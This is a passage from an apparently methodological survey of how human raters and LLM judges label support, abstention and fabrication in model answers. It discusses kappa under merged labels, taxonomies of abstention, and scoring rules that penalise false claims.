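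How often raters need the middle label also depends on the size of the unit. The judge found full support for 59.3% of Claude Opus 5's sentences with fewer than 25 words, but for only 28.1% of those with 35 or more. A longer sentence has more details that a quote may not cover.

Raters hardly need a middle label when material splits cleanly into parts. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, asked three models with web search to write bibliography entries for 931 papers. They scored up to nine fields per entry, including author, title and venue. The models got 83.6% of fields right, but 50.9% of entries were entirely correct. With about eight scored fields per entry, independent errors would have left about 23% of entries entirely correct, so the errors must cluster in certain entries.

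Rao and Callison-Burch found two patterns behind this. In some entries, the author, title and venue were all wrong because the model had described a different paper. In others, a single field had a wrong number or a formatting mistake. The label "partially correct" would cover both an entry with one wrong page number and an entry that described the wrong paper but happened to have the right year.

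This method works because a bibliography field has a recorded correct value, which most claims in prose don't. The researchers still had to allow for papers that exist both as a preprint and as a published article, since the two versions can have different years.

### Where raters draw the line

The main objection to graded labels is that raters put the boundaries in different places. In *SimInter* (Shahabi, Roshandel and colleagues, 2026), a program wrote profiles of film viewers based on simulated interviews, and three graduate students judged whether the interviews supported 105 claims from these profiles. The claims were short statements about a person's tastes and habits, so the results apply more to the rating scale than to long answers.

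The students labelled each claim "supported", "partially supported", "unsupported" or "contradicted". Partial support meant that the interview contained relevant material that didn't fully justify the claim, for instance because the claim was more specific or stronger than the material. This definition combines mixed support with weak evidence. The students rated their confidence separately on a five-point scale, with an average of 3.00.

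Claims about how someone makes decisions were especially hard to label. One profile called a viewer's style "rational" and cited a remark about the "steady momentum of a good crime thriller". A reader could call that weak evidence or no evidence. Of the students' labels for these claims, 66.7% were "partially supported" and 21.4% were "unsupported".

| Rater | "Supported" | At least "partially supported" |
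|---|---|---|
| A | 68.6% | 93.3% |
| B | 41.9% | 98.1% |
| C | 24.8% | 88.6% |

The raters differ much more in the first column than in the second. Rater C seems to have required nearly the same wording in the interview, while A and B accepted paraphrases. Each claim has three pairs of raters, and in 32% of these pairs one rater chose "supported" and the other "partially supported". These pairs make up about three quarters of all disagreements. Shahabi and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions didn't state how much evidence "supported" required, and that the raters had no practice round in which to compare their standards.

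The main result depends on whether partially supported claims count as supported. By majority vote, 41.0% of the claims were supported and 94.3% were at least partially supported. Shahabi and colleagues defend the higher figure partly by noting that each pair of raters chose the same or neighbouring labels for 97% to 98% of claims. But nearly all the labels were "supported" or "partially supported", which are neighbours. If raters B and C had assigned labels at random while keeping their own label frequencies, they would still have chosen the same or neighbouring labels for roughly 95% of claims.

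Language models also draw the line in different places. Two other judges labelled the same 7,049 sentences in the clinical study.

| Judge | Fully supported | Partially supported | Unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55.4% | 42.9% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 53.0% | 45.8% | 1.2% |
| Grok-4.3 | 43.3% | 48.1% | 8.6% |

Grok-4.3 used the middle label only slightly more often than the others, but it was stricter at both boundaries. It labelled fewer sentences "fully supported" and put about five times as many in the lowest category as DeepSeek-V4-Flash did. A similar share of middle labels therefore doesn't show that two raters apply the label to the same sentences. With "unsupported" and "contradicted" merged into one class, Cohen's kappa with DeepSeek-V4-Flash was 0.788 for GPT-5-mini and 0.647 for Grok-4.3.

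A middle label can also attract cases that raters find hard to place. Baiamonte, Zeinalipour and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-SFT*, had people grade the quality of training examples from A (fully correct) to D (unusable), with B for minor problems. They describe B as an "attractor" because raters often chose it for borderline cases between A and C. The scale measured quality rather than support, but "partially supported" gives raters the same option when they are unsure. One safeguard was that raters who chose B, C or D also had to name the type of error.

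### Why merging labels can raise or lower kappa

When two raters disagree mostly about neighbouring labels, merging those labels can raise or lower kappa. Merging never lowers raw agreement, because it can't create a new disagreement. But it lowers both the actual disagreement and the disagreement expected by chance, and kappa rises only if the actual disagreement falls by the larger proportion.

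The table shows the effect of reducing all labels to two in three studies. The expected disagreement and the clinical study's merged results were calculated from the published figures.

| Two raters and the merged classes | Actual disagreement, before → after | Expected by chance, before → after | Cohen's kappa, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewer profiles, A and B: any support / none | 40.0% → 6.7% | 57% → 8.3% | 0.30 → 0.20 |
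| Viewer profiles, A and C: any support / none | 54.3% → 10.5% | 67% → 16.6% | 0.19 → 0.37 |
| Viewer profiles, B and C: any support / none | 30.5% → 11.4% | 53% → 12.9% | 0.43 → 0.11 |
| Minerva-7B answers: corrected / not corrected | 32% → 16% | 70% → 50% | 0.54 → 0.68 |
| Clinical quotes: full support / anything less | 8.6% → 5.7% | 58% → 50% | 0.853 → 0.886 |
| Clinical quotes: any support / none | 8.6% → 4.3% | 58% → 19% | 0.853 → 0.776 |

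For the viewer profiles, merging "supported" with "partially supported" raised raw agreement to between 89% and 93%. Raters A and C had disagreed about that boundary more than any other pair, so they gained the most, and their kappa nearly doubled. B and C had already agreed about it fairly often, so merging mainly removed the distinction their agreement depended on.

Few claims were rejected under the merged labels. The published percentages imply that B rejected only two of the 105 claims and C rejected 12, with one rejected by both. Their kappa was 0.11, but one more shared rejection would have raised it a lot. AC1, which tends to be high when one label is rare, was 0.89. Neither figure shows that the three raters could reliably pick out unsupported claims.

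The Minerva-7B answers come from an experiment by Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*. They asked this small Italian model questions that assumed something false, such as how many people live in London, the capital of France. When the model accepted a falsehood, they suppressed the internal signal for it and had the model answer again. Two people then labelled the answers without knowing which came from this treatment and which from a control. For each of the 25 treated answers, they chose one of five labels: corrected, partially corrected, unchanged, degraded or already correct.

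The raters gave 17 of the 25 answers the same label (68%). When only "corrected" counted as a success, they agreed on 21 (84%). One rater had labelled 13 answers as corrected and the other 11, so the two classes were almost equal in size. This kept the disagreement expected by chance high, at 50%, while the actual disagreement halved, so kappa rose from 0.54 to 0.68.

In an earlier round, one of the two raters was a language model, and kappa was 0.42 with five labels and 0.76 with two. Davide and Collovà report that the model used only three of the five labels across 50 judgments, and never chose "degraded" or "already correct". Merging labels hides such omissions, so a rater who skips part of the scale can still reach high agreement on the merged labels. But with 25 answers, the difference between 0.76 and 0.68 on two labels amounts to a single answer. The researchers also renamed one label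 after that round because raters had misread it, which may explain some of the change on the five-label scale.

In the clinical study, two of the researchers labelled 70 sentences and their quotes without seeing the judge's verdicts. Kappa between them was 0.853 on three classes, with "unsupported" and "contradicted" combined. Their kappas with the judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, were 0.858 and 0.810, so it agreed with them about as closely as they agreed with each other. These figures are much higher than those for the viewer profiles. The raters had helped design the study, and checking a sentence against a short quote is easier than searching a whole interview for signs of someone's character.

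The last two rows of the table use the same 70 pairs of human labels. Separating full support from everything else splits the sample almost in half, and kappa rises. Separating any support from none leaves only seven or eight sentences in the smaller class, and kappa falls even though the raters disagree on three sentences instead of six.

### Samples balanced by a judge's labels

For the clinical study, Zhang and colleagues chose 70 sentences according to the judge's labels, taking 30 that it had called fully supported, 30 that it had called partially supported and 10 that it had placed in neither group. With a random sample of 70, the study would have had about one sentence from the last group and could hardly have tested whether people agreed about missing support.

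The balancing probably didn't inflate the judge's agreement with the two human raters. Weighting each of the judge's categories by its share of all 7,049 sentences raises the kappas from the published 0.858 and 0.810 to roughly 0.88 and 0.85, though this estimate relies on only ten sentences for the rarest category. The raters' kappa with each other can't be adjusted in the same way because the published tables don't show how often they agreed within each of the judge's categories.

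Shahabi and colleagues did report agreement within categories in a second test. An automatic auditor had checked simulated interview turns for invented or stereotyped content, removing some, flagging but keeping others, and passing the rest. Three of the researchers labelled 35 turns from each group without knowing the auditor's decisions. Fleiss' kappa was 0.664 for all 105 turns but only 0.27 to 0.34 within the individual groups.

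Much of the overall agreement therefore came from the contrast between groups. The raters could tell removed turns from passed ones, but they agreed much less about turns that the auditor had treated alike. Some of this drop is the usual effect of prevalence, because most turns within a group had the same label. Even so, the overall figure depends on the equal group sizes. Removed turns made up a third of this sample, but the auditor removed only 196 turns from 300 interviews, or about 13% of the interviewee's turns.

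### Half credit and distances on the scale

Researchers who keep the middle label often have to turn it into a number, usually by giving it half credit. The overall score is then halfway between the share of units with full support and the share with at least some support.

Half credit assumes that going from no support to partial support is worth as much as going from partial to full support. The clinical results show how much can depend on this. Among sentences with an accurate quote, 44.1% of Claude Haiku 4.5's had full support and 83.1% had at least partial support. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 37.8% and 99.7%. With half credit, Opus leads by 68.8% to 63.6%. With quarter credit, Haiku leads by 53.8% to 53.3%. The order changes when partial support is worth about 0.27. (Haiku did far worse at providing accurate quotes in the first place, and these percentages leave out the claims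 without one.)

There is rarely a good reason to score a partial-support label as 0.5 rather than, say, 0.27. If the label records mixed support, the right credit is the share of the unit's claims that are supported, which differs from unit to unit. If the label records weak evidence, half credit treats the claim as half established, although a rater may think the evidence makes it only slightly more likely. If the label records the rater's doubt, the score partly measures the rater's confidence.

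Weighted kappa, which counts disagreements between distant labels more heavily, relies on similar assumptions. The common quadratic version squares the distance between labels, so on the four-label scale for viewer profiles, a disagreement between "supported" and "contradicted" counts nine times as much as one between "supported" and "partially supported". Quadratic weighting gave kappas of 0.40 to 0.52, compared with 0.19 to 0.43 without weights.

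The order of these labels is reasonable, but the equal steps between them are harder to defend. The step from "unsupported" to "contradicted" is as large as the step from "supported" to "partially supported". For someone reading a medical answer, a source that contradicts the advice is probably a bigger problem than a quote that leaves out one detail. Researchers can choose other weights, but they should explain them and show whether they change the conclusions.

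### When to collect grades and report two classes

Collecting graded labels and reporting two classes is sound when the division matches a decision someone has to make. A clinician who wants to rely on a quote without opening the guideline needs full support, so partial support should count as a failure. Someone looking for quotes unrelated to the claims they are meant to support can count partial support as a pass. Anyone with a different question can still use the original grades.

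Davide and Collovà used five labels. Their experiment tested whether suppressing a falsehood corrected the answer, so they based their results on "corrected" against everything else and used the finer labels only for description. They calculated agreement before the raters discussed their differences.

The meaning of the middle label affects which merging rule is valid. Under the all-claims rule, a unit with mixed support fails. A unit with weak evidence passes or fails depending on the researcher's standard of proof. A unit labelled this way because the rater was unsure doesn't belong in either class and should go to adjudication. A single merging rule can't treat these cases differently if they all have the same label.

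Merged labels can also differ from the labels raters would give if they had only two to choose from. A rater with a middle option can put a difficult case there, and the researcher's rule then determines its final label. Without that option, the rater would have to decide and might choose differently. High agreement on merged labels therefore doesn't guarantee that raters would agree as closely on a yes-or-no question.

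Researchers should fix the rule for dividing the labels before anyone sees the data. Four ordered labels can be split into two classes in three ways, and a researcher who tries them all can report the most favourable result. For the clinical quotes, the researcher could cite a kappa of 0.886 for full support against anything less, or raw agreement of 95.7% for any support against none, and either choice would sound reasonable afterwards. If the right division isn't clear in advance, the researcher can test the labels on a small practice set and leave that set out of the results.

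Baiamonte and colleagues merged grades A and B after noticing how raters used them, and calculated agreement only on the merged scale. (Bologna and colleagues also shortened their five-point scale before measuring agreement.) Agreement on the merged scale was at least 0.87 for every dataset and language, measured by AC2, a weighted version of AC1. But in most cases over 90% of the examples fell into the merged class. Two people who assigned that class to 95% of examples at random, and C to the rest, would have an AC2 of about 0.97. Without agreement figures for the original four grades, readers can't check whether the boundary between A and B was the unstable one.

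A full table of how often each pair of labels occurred together avoids this problem and takes little space. Zhang and colleagues published such tables for their 70 sentences, so readers can calculate kappa for either way of merging the labels.

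## Labelling abstention and hedging

If responses are labelled only "fabricated" or "not fabricated", one that corrects the user, one that admits ignorance and one that avoids the subject all count as "not fabricated". Gosmar and Dahl (2026) counted these outcomes separately in *Hallucination Mitigation with Agentic AI, Nested Learning, and AI Sustainability*. They gave a chain of three AI agents 93 prompts, each asking for details about something invented, such as a World Health Organization trial proving that gene editing carries no risk. By majority vote of three raters, the last agent's response treated the invention as real in 10 cases (10.8%).

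The other 83 responses would count as "not fabricated" for the invented item. Only 56 of them stated that the item was false or that nobody could verify it. The remaining 27, or 29.0% of all responses, discussed the topic without mentioning the item. A user who read one of those would have no reason to doubt that the trial took place.

Raters therefore have to find an abstention in the text and can't infer it from the absence of fabrication. A response can also contain both fabrication and abstention, as the Tolvik answer does, so a study needs to record each.

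### Seven alternatives to a plain answer

The table shows seven replies to the question "Who built the Tolvik Bridge?", which the source text doesn't answer.

| Type | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full abstention | A statement of not knowing, with no answer | "I don't know who built it." |
| Partial abstention | An answer to some of the request, with the rest withheld | "Marta Lindqvist designed it, but I don't know who built it." |
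| Policy refusal | A refusal based on a rule about what the model may discuss | "I can't share details about public infrastructure." |
| Premise denial | A statement that something the question takes for granted is false | "There is no Tolvik Bridge." |
| Hedged claim | An answer with stated doubt | "It was probably a local firm." |
| Vague answer | An answer without stated doubt, but too general to be useful | "A construction company built it." |
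| Silence | Text on the subject that doesn't address the question | "The bridge opened in 1931." |

Vague answers are easy to overlook because they are usually true. In an example from Goren and colleagues, Google's Bard chatbot claimed in 2023 that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system. Without "very first", the claim would have been correct and still informative. An answer like "A construction company built it" is also likely to be correct, but it tells the user almost nothing.

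Goren and colleagues measure this difference by how much a claim narrows the possibilities. "Born in London", for instance, rules out most people. Raters could apply a rougher version of this test by asking whether the reply rules out any answer the user would have seriously considered.

### Where studies draw the lines

Studies differ on whether several of these types count as abstention. Wen and colleagues use a broad definition that includes refusing on policy grounds, refuting the question and answering cautiously with a disclaimer. They exclude ignoring or reframing the question, which they treat as a failure to follow instructions. *AbstentionBench* also uses a broad definition but excludes safety refusals because the benchmark concerns uncertainty.

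Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DECLINECRAFT*, define the categories more narrowly. Their benchmark has questions about the video game Minecraft, including 300 about features that the game's wiki documented only after March 2025. The models could consult wiki pages from before that date. One question was how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The correct answer was four, but the older pages covered only leather, iron, gold and diamond armor.

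Thakur and colleagues give separate labels to three models' replies about how many points copper horse armor provides, and count only the abstention as correct. In that reply, the model said the pages didn't contain the answer. Another model said that copper horse armor was not a recognized item and would therefore provide zero points, which is a premise denial. A third, working without the pages, answered eight.

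| Reply | Wen and colleagues | *AbstentionBench* | Thakur and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy refusal | Abstention | Left out | No rule |
| Premise denial | Abstention | Abstention | Separate label |
| Hedged claim | Form of abstention | Abstention if the doubt is clear enough | Answer |
| "I don't know", then a guess | Partial abstention | Abstention if the doubt is clear enough | Answer |
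| Silence on the question | Not abstention | No rule | Answer |

The rules on premise denial differ partly because the questions differ. *AbstentionBench* includes questions with false premises, such as whether leopards with wings fly faster than birds, and "Leopards don't have wings" is a good reply to that one. Copper horse armor, by contrast, does exist, and a missing page in an old document is not enough to show that it doesn't.

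Counting premise denials as abstentions can change a study's findings. When models answered the 300 questions without documents, they abstained on 17.1% on average. Counting denials would have raised this to 49.5%. With documents retrieved once, the Qwen3.5 models abstained on 35.1% and Command A on 69.7%. Counting denials would have made their rates nearly identical, at 73.9% and 72.0%.

Thakur and colleagues also found that, without documents, turning on a model's step-by-step reasoning significantly reduced abstention in 8 of 13 models. There was no overall reduction when denials, such as "that doesn't exist", were counted as abstentions, because reasoning had mostly replaced "I don't know" with denials.

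A broad definition of abstention has a different problem with long responses. *AbstentionBench* counts a detailed response as an abstention if it answers only some parts of the request. By that standard, the whole Tolvik response could count as an abstention, even though it includes an invented price.

### How far raters agree

Thakur and colleagues had three computer science students label 70 replies as abstentions, premise denials or answers. The sample contained equal numbers of replies from each of the three labels that an LLM judge had already assigned. The students' mean pairwise Cohen's kappa was 0.57 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.68). When the researchers merged abstention with premise denial, kappa rose to 0.67 (0.51 to 0.80).

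If the students used the three labels about equally often, these kappas correspond to raw agreement of roughly 71% and 85%. Merging the two non-answer labels would then have removed about half of the disagreements. In the other half, the students disagreed about whether the reply had answered the question, which is a more basic problem than disagreeing about the kind of non-answer.

If a model lacked an answer, the prompt told it to write that the context did not contain the answer and that it would need to know more. In nine of the 70 replies, models wrote this sentence and then added that the item didn't exist, so the reply contained both an abstention and a denial. The researchers' rule was to label such replies as denials, and at least two students did so for seven of the nine.

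Thakur and colleagues attribute most of the disagreements to these nine replies. But leaving them out raised the judge's mean kappa with the students only from 0.74 to 0.79, so many disagreements between the judge and individual students must have concerned other replies. The attribution better fits the judge's disagreements with the majority label, which occurred on only 4% of items.

Gosmar and Dahl's three raters used five ordered codes for how a response treated the invented item:

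- 0: refutes it
- 1: states that it can't be verified
- 2: never mentions it
- 3: treats it as real, with cautious wording
- 4: treats it as real without hedging

Codes 3 and 4 both counted as endorsement, so a response that accepted the invention counted as endorsing it even if it hedged. Krippendorff's alpha for ordered labels was 0.586, below the conventional minimum of 0.667. For individual pairs of raters, it ranged from 0.499 to 0.712. The disagreement mostly came from one rater's use of code 2, the code for silence.

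The share of responses judged to endorse the invention ranged from 6.5% to 19.4% depending on the rater, so the main result, 10.8% by majority vote, is less certain than it looks. Gosmar and Dahl noticed that revising one rule would raise alpha to 0.683 and lower the endorsement rate to 6.5%, but they left the rule unchanged because they had already seen where the raters disagreed.

The position of silence on the scale is also questionable. Alpha for ordered labels counts a disagreement between silence and "can't be verified" as small because the codes are adjacent. The difference is large for the user, since only the second response contains a warning. Gosmar and Dahl report silence separately from endorsement and non-endorsement, which avoids this problem in the percentages but not in alpha.

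LLM judges also had trouble scoring silent responses. Gosmar and Dahl's original judge scored from 0 to 1 how clearly each response marked its subject as unreal or uncertain. It gave silent responses an average of 0.74, not far below the 0.95 it gave outright refutations. Another model, given revised instructions, scored the silent responses at 0.18.

For *AbstentionBench*, three of the researchers labelled 300 responses as full abstention, partial abstention or no abstention. They discussed every response they disagreed on and then settled on a label. They don't report how often they agreed before discussion, so readers can't tell whether partial abstention was hard to recognise. The published 88% accuracy is how often an LLM judge matched the final labels.

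Agreement is much higher for short factual answers. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, used an LLM grader with instructions from SimpleQA, which sort replies into correct, incorrect and not attempted. On 240 randomly chosen replies, the grader matched adjudicated labels 97.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.95. These figures don't measure how well two people agree before adjudication.

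A simpler program matched the same labels only 83.8% of the time. It compared answers with a list of accepted ones and looked for an abstention phrase in the first sentence. Checking only the first sentence is risky for mixed responses such as the Tolvik answer, where the abstention comes in the fourth sentence and a guess follows it.

None of these studies measured human agreement about abstention in long responses that also contain supported and invented claims. Each Minecraft question concerns one fact. Gosmar and Dahl's final responses averaged 45 words, and Moon's questions called for short answers. *AbstentionBench* comes closest because it allows long responses and has a label for partial abstention, but it reports no figure for agreement before discussion.

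### Warranted abstention and honest abstention

A rater who has the source can judge whether an abstention was *warranted*, meaning that the available evidence didn't contain the answer. "I could not find who built it" is warranted because the Tolvik source doesn't name a builder. Thakur and colleagues give an example of an unwarranted abstention. A player asked which creature would make a cave spider run away, and the model replied that the context did not contain the answer, although the first passage supplied to it stated that cave spiders are scared of armadillos.

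Researchers also have to decide what counts as available evidence. In one test, Thakur and colleagues gave models a single passage and told them to answer only from it. The models declined 33% to 78% of the answerable questions. When the prompt also allowed them to use their own knowledge, they declined 5% to 19%. Only 46% of the answerable questions came with the passage they were written from, so the passage justified many of the extra abstentions, even though the model might have known the answer.

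A rater can't tell from the text whether the model was honest about what it knew. A model that learned the builder's name in training and one that never encountered it can both write "I don't know". Checking the source doesn't help, because it doesn't record what either model learned.

The wording of an instruction can also change how often a model abstains. Moon told 12 versions of small open-weight models to abstain if their chance of being correct was below 75%. Adding an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. The models' knowledge was the same throughout, so the extra abstentions can't be taken as evidence that the models didn't know the answers.

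Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) saw a smaller effect on *AbstentionBench* in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*. An untuned 14-billion-parameter model abstained on 19.9% of questions under an ordinary prompt and 32.5% when the prompt explicitly mentioned abstention.

Evidence about honesty has to come from outside the response. Thakur and colleagues chose facts newer than the models' published training cut-offs and checked whether the models could answer without documents. Moon asked the same questions at several thresholds. A model whose estimate of its chances stays fixed shouldn't decline a question at a 50% threshold and then answer it at 90%. One model made inconsistent decisions of this kind on up to 40% of questions. This rules out consistent use of the threshold but doesn't show that the model was hiding anything.

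Training can also teach a model to use phrases that express doubt. *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (2025) describes a method that has a model draft solutions to problems, finds the first error in each draft and replaces everything from there on with "Unsure from here". The model then learns from these edited drafts. A rater who sees the phrase in a later response can check whether the model stopped before making a mistake, but not whether it was unsure.

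The words "I could not find" imply that the model searched. A rater with a log of the model's actions could check this. Without a log, the label should record that the response abstained and that the evidence warranted it, but should not judge whether the model was honest about searching.

### A two-step code for long responses

Raters can code a long response in two steps. First, a rater lists the items the user asked for and records what the response asserts about each one, using the seven types above and an eighth for plain claims. Then a rater compares each entry with the evidence and decides whether it was warranted.

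The table applies this to the Tolvik answer. The user asked for the bridge's history, including its cost and builder.

| Item | Step 1: what the response asserts | Step 2: whether the source warrants it |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Plain claim: 1931 | Yes |
| Designer | Plain claim: Marta Lindqvist | Yes |
| Cost | Plain claim: 2.4 million kroner | No, but an abstention would have been warranted |
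| Closure | Plain claims: in 1974, after a flood | Yes for the year, no for the flood |
| Builder | Abstention, then a hedged claim: a local firm | Yes for the abstention, no for the guess |

The builder gets two entries because the response both abstains and guesses. Recording both lets readers later apply whichever study's rule they prefer.

The second step needs a different test for each type. A premise denial is warranted only if the evidence shows the premise is false. A hedged claim needs some supporting evidence, but less than a plain claim. A vague answer can be true but leave out detail, so the rater should note whether the source was more specific. If the response doesn't address an item, the rater can record whether the source contained the answer. The rater has to judge a policy refusal against the policy, because the source has no bearing on it.

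Keeping the steps apart also stops a rater's view of the right answer from affecting how they read the response. *AbstentionBench* gives its LLM judge a label stating whether the model should have abstained, but warns the judge that the label may be unreliable. The judge could still lean towards the label when a reply is borderline. Thakur and colleagues' students saw only the question and the reply, which shows that people can do the first step without the evidence.

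Raters can code silence more easily with a list of items written in advance. Tian and Rizoiu's raters agreed far better about specific claims, such as whether an answer names a bridge's builder, than about whether a text was responsive. The list should contain only what the user requested. If someone asks for a bridge's history, leaving out its weight limit doesn't count as silence.

Studies that use such a code should report agreement separately for each step. Poor agreement on the first step suggests that the types need clearer definitions, while poor agreement on the second suggests that raters disagree about the evidence, such as whether repairs imply a flood. The studies above don't test this code on long responses, so it is unknown how well raters would agree.

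### How abstention enters a score

SimpleQA, the short-answer precedent for scoring abstention, grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Because "not attempted" is separate from "incorrect", a researcher can decide how much to penalize an unanswered question. A researcher can also give these grades to each requested item in a long response, but must then combine them.

Suppose a user asks for ten facts. Response A makes ten claims, seven supported and three false. Response B makes five claims, all supported, and withholds the other five.

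| Measure | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (share of claims made that are supported) | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Number of supported claims | 7 | 5 |
| F1 (precision combined with the share of the ten facts supplied) | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Supported claims minus 1/3 per false claim | 6 | 5 |
| Supported claims minus 2/3 per false claim | 5 | 5 |
| Supported claims minus 3 per false claim | −2 | 5 |

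B scores higher on precision, and its lead would be larger over a longer, riskier response. A response with one safe claim and nine abstentions would also score perfectly on precision. A has more supported claims, but that count leaves out its errors. A scores slightly higher on F1, which *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* uses to balance correctness against completeness.

If each false claim carries a penalty p, which response scores higher depends on the size of p. The two tie when 7 − 3p = 5, which gives p = 2/3. Moon tests a scoring rule proposed by Kalai and colleagues that makes such a penalty easier to interpret. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention t. Answering then scores higher on average than abstaining when the chance of being correct is above t. This rule ranks responses the same way as one that gives abstentions 0 and deducts t/(1 − t) for each wrong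 answer. A penalty of 2/3 corresponds to t = 0.4, and both responses then score 7, because B gets 5 for its claims and 5 × 0.4 = 2 for its abstentions.

If A also got B's five facts right, then two of A's other five claims were supported, or 40%, which explains the tie at 0.4. Attempting those five was worthwhile only if a 40% chance of being right was good enough. It probably is for a pub quiz, but few people would accept it for a list of drug doses.

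A threshold of 75% corresponds to a penalty of 3, which gives A fewer points than a response that withheld everything. When told to use that threshold without the extra line about abstaining, all 12 of Moon's models also scored lower than they would have by never answering.

These scores don't show whether B's abstentions were warranted. If A's seven supported claims came from a source B could also use, the source contained at least seven of the ten facts, so B withheld at least two it could have supplied. The best response would have given all seven and abstained on the rest, and it would score at least as well as A and B on every measure in the table.

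Thakur and colleagues deal with this by reporting how often a model abstains on unanswerable questions and, separately, how often it attempts answerable ones. If the source lacked exactly the three facts that A got wrong, A attempted all seven answerable items and abstained on none of the three unanswerable ones. B attempted five of the seven (71%) and abstained on all three. The two rates show that A guesses too readily and B is too cautious, which a single score would hide.

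None of the measures in the table distinguishes between saying that information is being withheld and silently leaving it out. B gets the same score whether it lists the five missing facts or never mentions them. In mathematics, the method in *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* marks the gap with "Unsure from here", but in biographies it normally deletes incorrect claims without comment, so a reader would not know what was missing. The method raised the average share of correct claims from 51% to 87% for one model trained on four kinds of task, but made its answers roughly half as complete.

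Vague answers can also inflate a score. If A replaced its three false claims with safe statements such as "a construction company built it", it would have ten supported claims and a precision of 1.00. Goren and colleagues avoid this by weighting each claim by how much it narrows down the possibilities, so vague claims add little to the score. A study without such a measure could at least report how many of its supported claims were vague.

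## When raters agree and are wrong

Every coefficient discussed so far measures *reliability* (how consistently raters label the same items), not *validity* (whether the labels are right). If an answer invents a cost of 2.4 million kroner for the Tolvik Bridge, and two raters both misremember that as the real figure, they will agree and label it correct.

Poor reliability limits validity. If two raters choose between two labels and disagree about a claim, one of them must be wrong, so raters who disagree on 10% of claims have an average error rate of at least 5%. High reliability does not guarantee validity, because raters who never disagree may still be wrong about many claims.

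Kwok, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *MEDFABRIC*, found moderate agreement among raters who were barely better than chance at identifying fabricated medical answers. GPT-4o produced the fabrications by changing a detail in correct answers, for example turning "with head injuries" into "without head injuries". Three people with biomedical training then saw 120 pairs, each with an original answer and its altered version in random order, and had to identify the fabricated one. They were also given the question and a retrieved passage of evidence.

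The three raters had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42, but their majority vote had a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two classes) of 53.3%, and guessing would have given about 50%. Voting didn't help, since the raters individually scored 54.2%, 55.0% and 57.5%. A score of 53.3% corresponds to 64 correct choices out of 120, which is too close to the 60 expected from guessing to rule out luck.

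Independent mistakes can't explain this much agreement. With two possible answers, a kappa of 0.42 corresponds to raw agreement of about 71%. Raters who were each right 56% of the time and made independent mistakes would agree on only 51% of pairs. Any two raters must therefore have picked the same wrong answer on roughly 30% of pairs. These figures are estimates because the raters could also answer "unsure", and Kwok and colleagues report more disputed pairs (73) than a two-way choice would produce at this kappa.

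Kwok and colleagues think the raters failed because the passages often lacked the fact needed to show that a word was invented. They checked the disputed pairs against the full source documents and concluded that 85.8% of the 120 alterations were genuine errors. But GPT-4o scored 89.5% when given retrieved passages, and the retrieval program found the right passage at least 93% of the time. If the raters saw similar passages, they usually had the evidence and overlooked it.

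Some of the shared errors probably arose because the raters defined fabrication differently from the benchmark. Leaving out 14 pairs that were not outright contradictions raised the majority's score to 58.5%, which implies that the majority was right on only two of the 14. In most of these pairs, the alteration added a plausible claim that the source neither stated nor contradicted, which the benchmark counts as fabrication but the raters mostly didn't.

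### How shared misses raise agreement

In the earlier example of a hundred claims, each rater flagged six as fabricated, two of which both flagged. Suppose ten claims were fabricated and neither rater flagged a sound one. Each rater then missed four fabrications and labelled 96% of claims correctly. In the table, that accuracy stays the same and only the overlap between their misses changes.

| Overlap between misses | Fabrications found by at least one rater | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
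|---|---|---|---|
| Both miss the same four | 6 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Misses are independent | 8.4 on average | 95% | 0.57 |
| No fabrication missed by both | 10 | 92% | 0.29 |

The two raters with the lowest kappa together find every fabrication, while the pair with perfect agreement misses four. A researcher who chose raters only for their agreement would prefer the second pair.

Agreement is still some evidence that a label is right. When Chen and colleagues trained raters for TRIVIA+, individual raters were about 77% accurate, and labels on which two raters agreed were 89% accurate. If the raters had made mistakes independently and had only two labels to choose from, the labels they agreed on would have been 92% accurate. They had four, which makes two raters less likely to pick the same wrong label by chance, so 89% suggests that they shared some mistakes.

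Raters who rely on the same faulty evidence are particularly likely to share mistakes. In Kwok and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o scored 60.2% without evidence and 47.2% with a passage on the wrong subject. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, fell from 57.4% to 35.0%. Using a second model doesn't necessarily help, because models can fail on the same items. Qwen3-4B and the larger Qwen3-30B failed together on half of the pairs, compared with the 37% expected if their failures were independent.

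### Errors that first-pass raters missed

*Adjudication*, a further review that settles disputed or doubtful labels, can correct many mistakes. But if researchers adjudicate only disagreements, errors that every rater missed will stay in the data. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) therefore had an LLM judge look for more errors before adjudication.

The researchers used 541 chatbot responses to medical questions, mainly about cystic fibrosis and childhood infections. For 140 of these responses, the prompt instructed the model to insert an error, so the dataset doesn't show how often chatbots normally make errors. The researchers split the responses into sections at line breaks. Medical professionals, students in medical training and AI researchers did the first-pass labelling, and at least two of them labelled each of 1,741 sections that contained claims.

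Pairs of raters gave the same label 85% of the time, nearly always "no error", and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.15. The raters were unanimous on 1,339 sections, but they unanimously found an error in only six. GPT-5 then checked the sections, and Cecil and Freedman sent 834 to adjudication:

- 402 on which first-pass raters disagreed
- 389 that only GPT-5 had flagged
- 35 in which the prompt suggested there should be an error but nobody had found one
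- 8 that first-pass raters had flagged and GPT-5 had not

Medical experts and fact-checkers both adjudicated every section. The experts answered from their own knowledge, while the fact-checkers had to find a relevant published source. Both groups also read the earlier reviewers' comments. For some sections, two people from the same group gave verdicts.

| | Medical experts | Fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|
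| Error confirmed | 692 | 596 |
| No error | 120 | 172 |
| Two adjudicators disagreed | 22 | 66 |
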